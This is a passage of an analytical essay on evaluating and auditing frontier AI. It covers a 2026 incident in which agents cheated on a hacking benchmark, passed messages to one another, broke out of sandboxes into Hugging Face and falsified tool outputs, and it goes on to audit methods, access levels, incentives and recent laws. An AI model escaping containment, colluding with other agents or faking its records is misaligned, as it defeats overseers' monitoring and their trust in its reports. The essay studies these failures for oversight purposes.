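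The incident is more likely to reflect a recurring weakness than bad luck, because the conditions behind it were not rare. Agents had faced accidentally impossible tasks in May, when they also began leaving messages. They compromised the shared service in June, and agents running on a different internal model did so again on 19 July. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and that exact combination may be rare.

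The incident also raises doubts about the test's scores. According to the system card, an ExploitGym success counts only if a judge confirms that the agent exploited the intended flaw. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that its internal grader did not check this. OpenAI may apply the judge only when it prepares figures for publication, but a score directly from a grader without this check would count successful cheating as hacking skill.

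Any such judge also has to rely on a record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents did this on a small scale, mostly to test whether the method worked, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the original record afterwards. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two groups may be using different standards, since an unedited log can still contain a false entry.

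### A forecast that matched internal use

Some of the earlier evidence was consistent with later behaviour, including the cheating that METR detected and the system card's finding that Sol exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI based that finding partly on deployment simulation, whose results it can check against real behaviour.

OpenAI took the openings of real coding sessions by its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them. Another model simulated the computer systems' responses, so nothing real could be damaged. A monitor graded the results. Sol took level 3 actions, which a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored Sol's use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size.

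This agreement is good evidence that the simulation can rank two models for this kind of work. The evidence would be stronger if different methods had graded the simulated and real sessions, because a shared monitor misses the same kinds of behaviour in both. The simulated sessions were also fairly realistic. When Sol had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

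OpenAI makes similar forecasts for ChatGPT. For example, it predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's past conversations and compared the results with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This test is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

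Even a very accurate forecast of this kind would not have predicted the break-in, because it estimates what happens in ordinary conversations and coding sessions, which don't involve hundreds of agents trying to cheat on the same test.

### What incidents can prove

A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens or that a safeguard always works. After the July 2026 incident, for example, nobody could reasonably claim that OpenAI's sandboxes reliably contained its agents. But one incident can't refute a claim that a failure is rare, or show how often it happens.

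This is difficult partly because people only learn about incidents that somebody notices. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to trace it to its own agents. An OpenAI team had seen some of the activity in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand its significance until the July investigation. If the agents had never entered another company's systems, the public might not have heard about any of it. Failures that damage no system and anger no user are even less likely to become known.

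Incident counts also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. If $k$ is the number of known incidents, $N$ the number of times agents ran and $d$ the share of incidents that become known, the underlying rate is

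$$p = \frac{k}{N \times d}.$$

Suppose the 44 incidents came from 10 million runs. The incident rate is about 9 per million runs if half of all incidents become known, and 440 per million if only 1% do. Nobody knows the fraction that becomes known, $d$, and only the companies might know the number of runs, $N$.

The GPT-4o case comes closer to having a denominator, because OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of them, one of the five updates that passed review was bad enough to withdraw. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed. Even an exact figure wouldn't give the sensitivity of OpenAI's review, which also depends on how many faulty updates it stopped.

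Comparing companies by their incidents can be misleading. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. A fall in one company's count is also hard to interpret. METR wrote in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. An investigator of the break-in wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

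METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Better tracking would improve the count of known incidents. To estimate a monitor's error rate, a company would also need people to closely examine a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag. The July attack would be a poor sample for this purpose because the 700 agents were influencing one another and can't count as 700 independent failures.

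## What independent audits can and cannot establish

METR calls for independent investigations after something has gone wrong, but outsiders can also examine a developer's models, records and practices beforehand and report whether its safety claims hold up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons for such audits: much of the relevant evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. But a score can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, so the value of an audit depends on what the auditor does.

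### Four tasks for an auditor

Suppose a developer reports that its model lied on 12% of the items in an honesty benchmark, and concludes that the model can safely work inside the company with little supervision. An auditor could examine these claims in four ways.

An auditor can check the disclosure by comparing the published figure with the test logs. This would expose a misreported result or a worse run that the developer left out. Transparency ratings need this check because a developer earns points for publishing a statement whether or not it is true. But accurate reporting doesn't make the benchmark a good measure of honesty.

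Re-running the benchmark gives evidence about whether the score is reliable and whether the original test was run carefully. An auditor might find that the first result was a lucky run, that the grader was broken, or that the tested model differs from the one in use. But repeating the test can't reveal a flaw in the benchmark itself. On MASK, for instance, a model that dodges questions gets a high honesty score no matter who runs the test.

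Tests the developer has never seen are a better defence against Goodhart's law. A model that has learned tricks for one benchmark should do worse on new items that the tricks don't fit. A new test with a different method can also provide convergent evidence, but its results will still be misleading if it shares a flaw with the old test, or if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better.

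Finally, the auditor can accept the 12% figure and judge whether it supports the conclusion. A benchmark of short conversations provides little evidence about an agent with access to the company's computers, and 12% may be too high for unsupervised work anyway. This kind of review can reveal gaps in coverage, differences in scaffolding and badly chosen thresholds, sometimes without new data. For example, comparing xAI's deployment threshold with the content of MASK was enough to show that the test had little to do with loss of control.

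Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can accurately assess what it examined but still give a false picture of the company. Auditors might approve a well-controlled product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, or the developer might change the product's tools or filters soon after the audit. An audit that covered only GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

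### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains how access limits what an audit can find. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately. If a dangerous request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, which matters if someone could remove the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

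Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, so an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check for harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

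Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and used the system, including training data, source code and the results of internal tests. Auditors can use this information to trace a fault to its cause and to design tests for the problems that seem most likely. Training records can show, for example, whether the developer trained on material that resembles the benchmark, which is hard to establish from the model's answers.

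*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the complementary argument that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying the system provides direct evidence of its behavior, which documents alone can't provide, and doesn't require the auditor to understand its inner workings. The experiments with planted faults suggest that more access doesn't always help, since some tools that use a model's internal activity made the investigator less successful.

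Interviews with staff can reveal how people make decisions in practice. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had noticed agents leaving messages for one another. An auditor who could speak freely with them might have learned this in June, but one who could only query the released model could not have.

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

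| Level | Time and cost | Main forms of access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
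| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

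In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 currently infeasible.

The levels mainly describe how far an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the company. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer ran an honesty test as described, but the test could still measure something other than honesty. Brundage and colleagues separately ask auditors to check construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, so a high level should not be taken as evidence that auditors have established it.

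At AAL-2, auditors reproduce only a sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a company has run 50 tests and misreported three of them. If an auditor picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one misreported test is

$$1 - \frac{40 \times 39 \times 38}{50 \times 49 \times 48} \approx 50\%.$$

Reproducing 25 raises the chance to about 88%. If the company picks the sample, it can keep all three out of any sample of up to 47 tests.

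### Who chooses, pays and publishes

A developer can influence an audit by selecting the sample, choosing a lenient auditor, paying the auditor's fee, ending the contract or blocking publication. Trying several auditors is like testing several variants of a model, because the developer needs only one passing result.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should not depend on the result. They don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the companies they audit. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

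The best evidence that such rules matter comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system with 473 plants.

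About half of the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements found 59% over it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, describes false reports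 as 80% more likely under the old system. That understates the effect, because an 80% reduction means the old rate was five times the new one.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can distort their reports in the clients' favor, and that changing the incentives can largely correct this. AI companies that choose and pay their auditors create the same conflict of interest. But the trial tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

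Two differences make the result harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had enough auditors doing similar work to assign them at random, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced models. More importantly, a technician could return to a plant and measure its chimney emissions. Someone could similarly check an AI auditor's account of a log or repeat a benchmark run, but nobody can take a second, more direct measurement of whether a model is honest. There would therefore be no equivalent way to reward auditors for judging honesty accurately.

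The plants' response might not carry over to AI developers either. A plant that lowers its emissions to satisfy an accurate measurement has reduced pollution, but a developer that raises its model's audit score may have improved only the model's performance on the test.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits by law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York also regulate these developers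 but don't require such audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written shortly before the signing, the auditor must assess whether the company follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. These are mostly checks of disclosures and procedures. A company could pass by faithfully running a poor honesty test if its framework called for that test. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting process and protects employees who report violations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Their reports could reveal problems that an auditor's sample misses.

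Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define who may audit or what independence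 requires. She would benefit from stricter rules because her firm sells such audits, but she is right about the omission. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

Some developers now let outside evaluators work on their premises. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

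Anthropic announced a larger arrangement with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, a difference that matters for independence.

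On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

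The fourth project bears most directly on validity because it evaluates the quality of the developer's own tests, which few other announced audits do. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises findings for the public as well as the company.

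The terms on publication differ considerably.

| Evaluator and developer | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
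| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Critics say OpenAI's November terms fall short of the employee-like access for evaluators that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The blogger Zvi makes this argument in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. He quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

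Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The evaluators' findings may still be correct, and their right to describe these restrictions helps readers judge the findings. But if OpenAI chooses who is interviewed, the absence of concerns in those interviews is weak evidence that staff have none.

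### Objections to relying on audits

Independent auditors may use tests that nobody has validated. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who build such tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they don't show what it will do in ordinary use. That is a fair defence, but an auditor who wants to make claims about ordinary use needs better evidence, and being independent doesn't provide it. Auditors can improve their evidence by trying their tests on models with planted faults and publishing the detection and false alarm rates.

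There are also too few experts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring specialist subcontractors and using recent employees of AI companies for narrow technical work. Six people can still answer a narrow question well. Their report then supports a conclusion about that question, and readers need to know what the team had no time to examine.

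Deep access creates security risks because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. A more ambitious method uses isolated computing environments to keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. The available safeguards address much of the security concern about on-site work, though staff may speak less openly to an escorted visitor.

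Once customers, insurers or courts value a certificate, developers will have reason to aim for the certificate instead of safety. In the Illinois audits, for example, auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so the company can make the audit easier by promising less. A legal defence like the one SB 813 proposed would strengthen the incentive to aim for the certificate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and keep their test items secret, and that certificates lapse when a system changes materially. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to hold the auditors accountable. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. These rules would make it harder to pass with a poor system, but they wouldn't remove the incentive, so someone would have to keep checking whether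 certified systems cause fewer problems than uncertified ones.

That last check is possible for failures that people notice, but for hidden ones an auditor has the same problem as the developer. Apollo, for example, will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. With good access, it could establish that OpenAI's monitors covered the relevant systems, that staff followed up alerts, and that nobody left out awkward cases. It could also search the logs itself and might find attempts that OpenAI had missed. But if it found none, it would have no independent record of successful concealment to check that result against. Audits can correct dishonest or careless measurement, but they can't by themselves supply a missing criterion.
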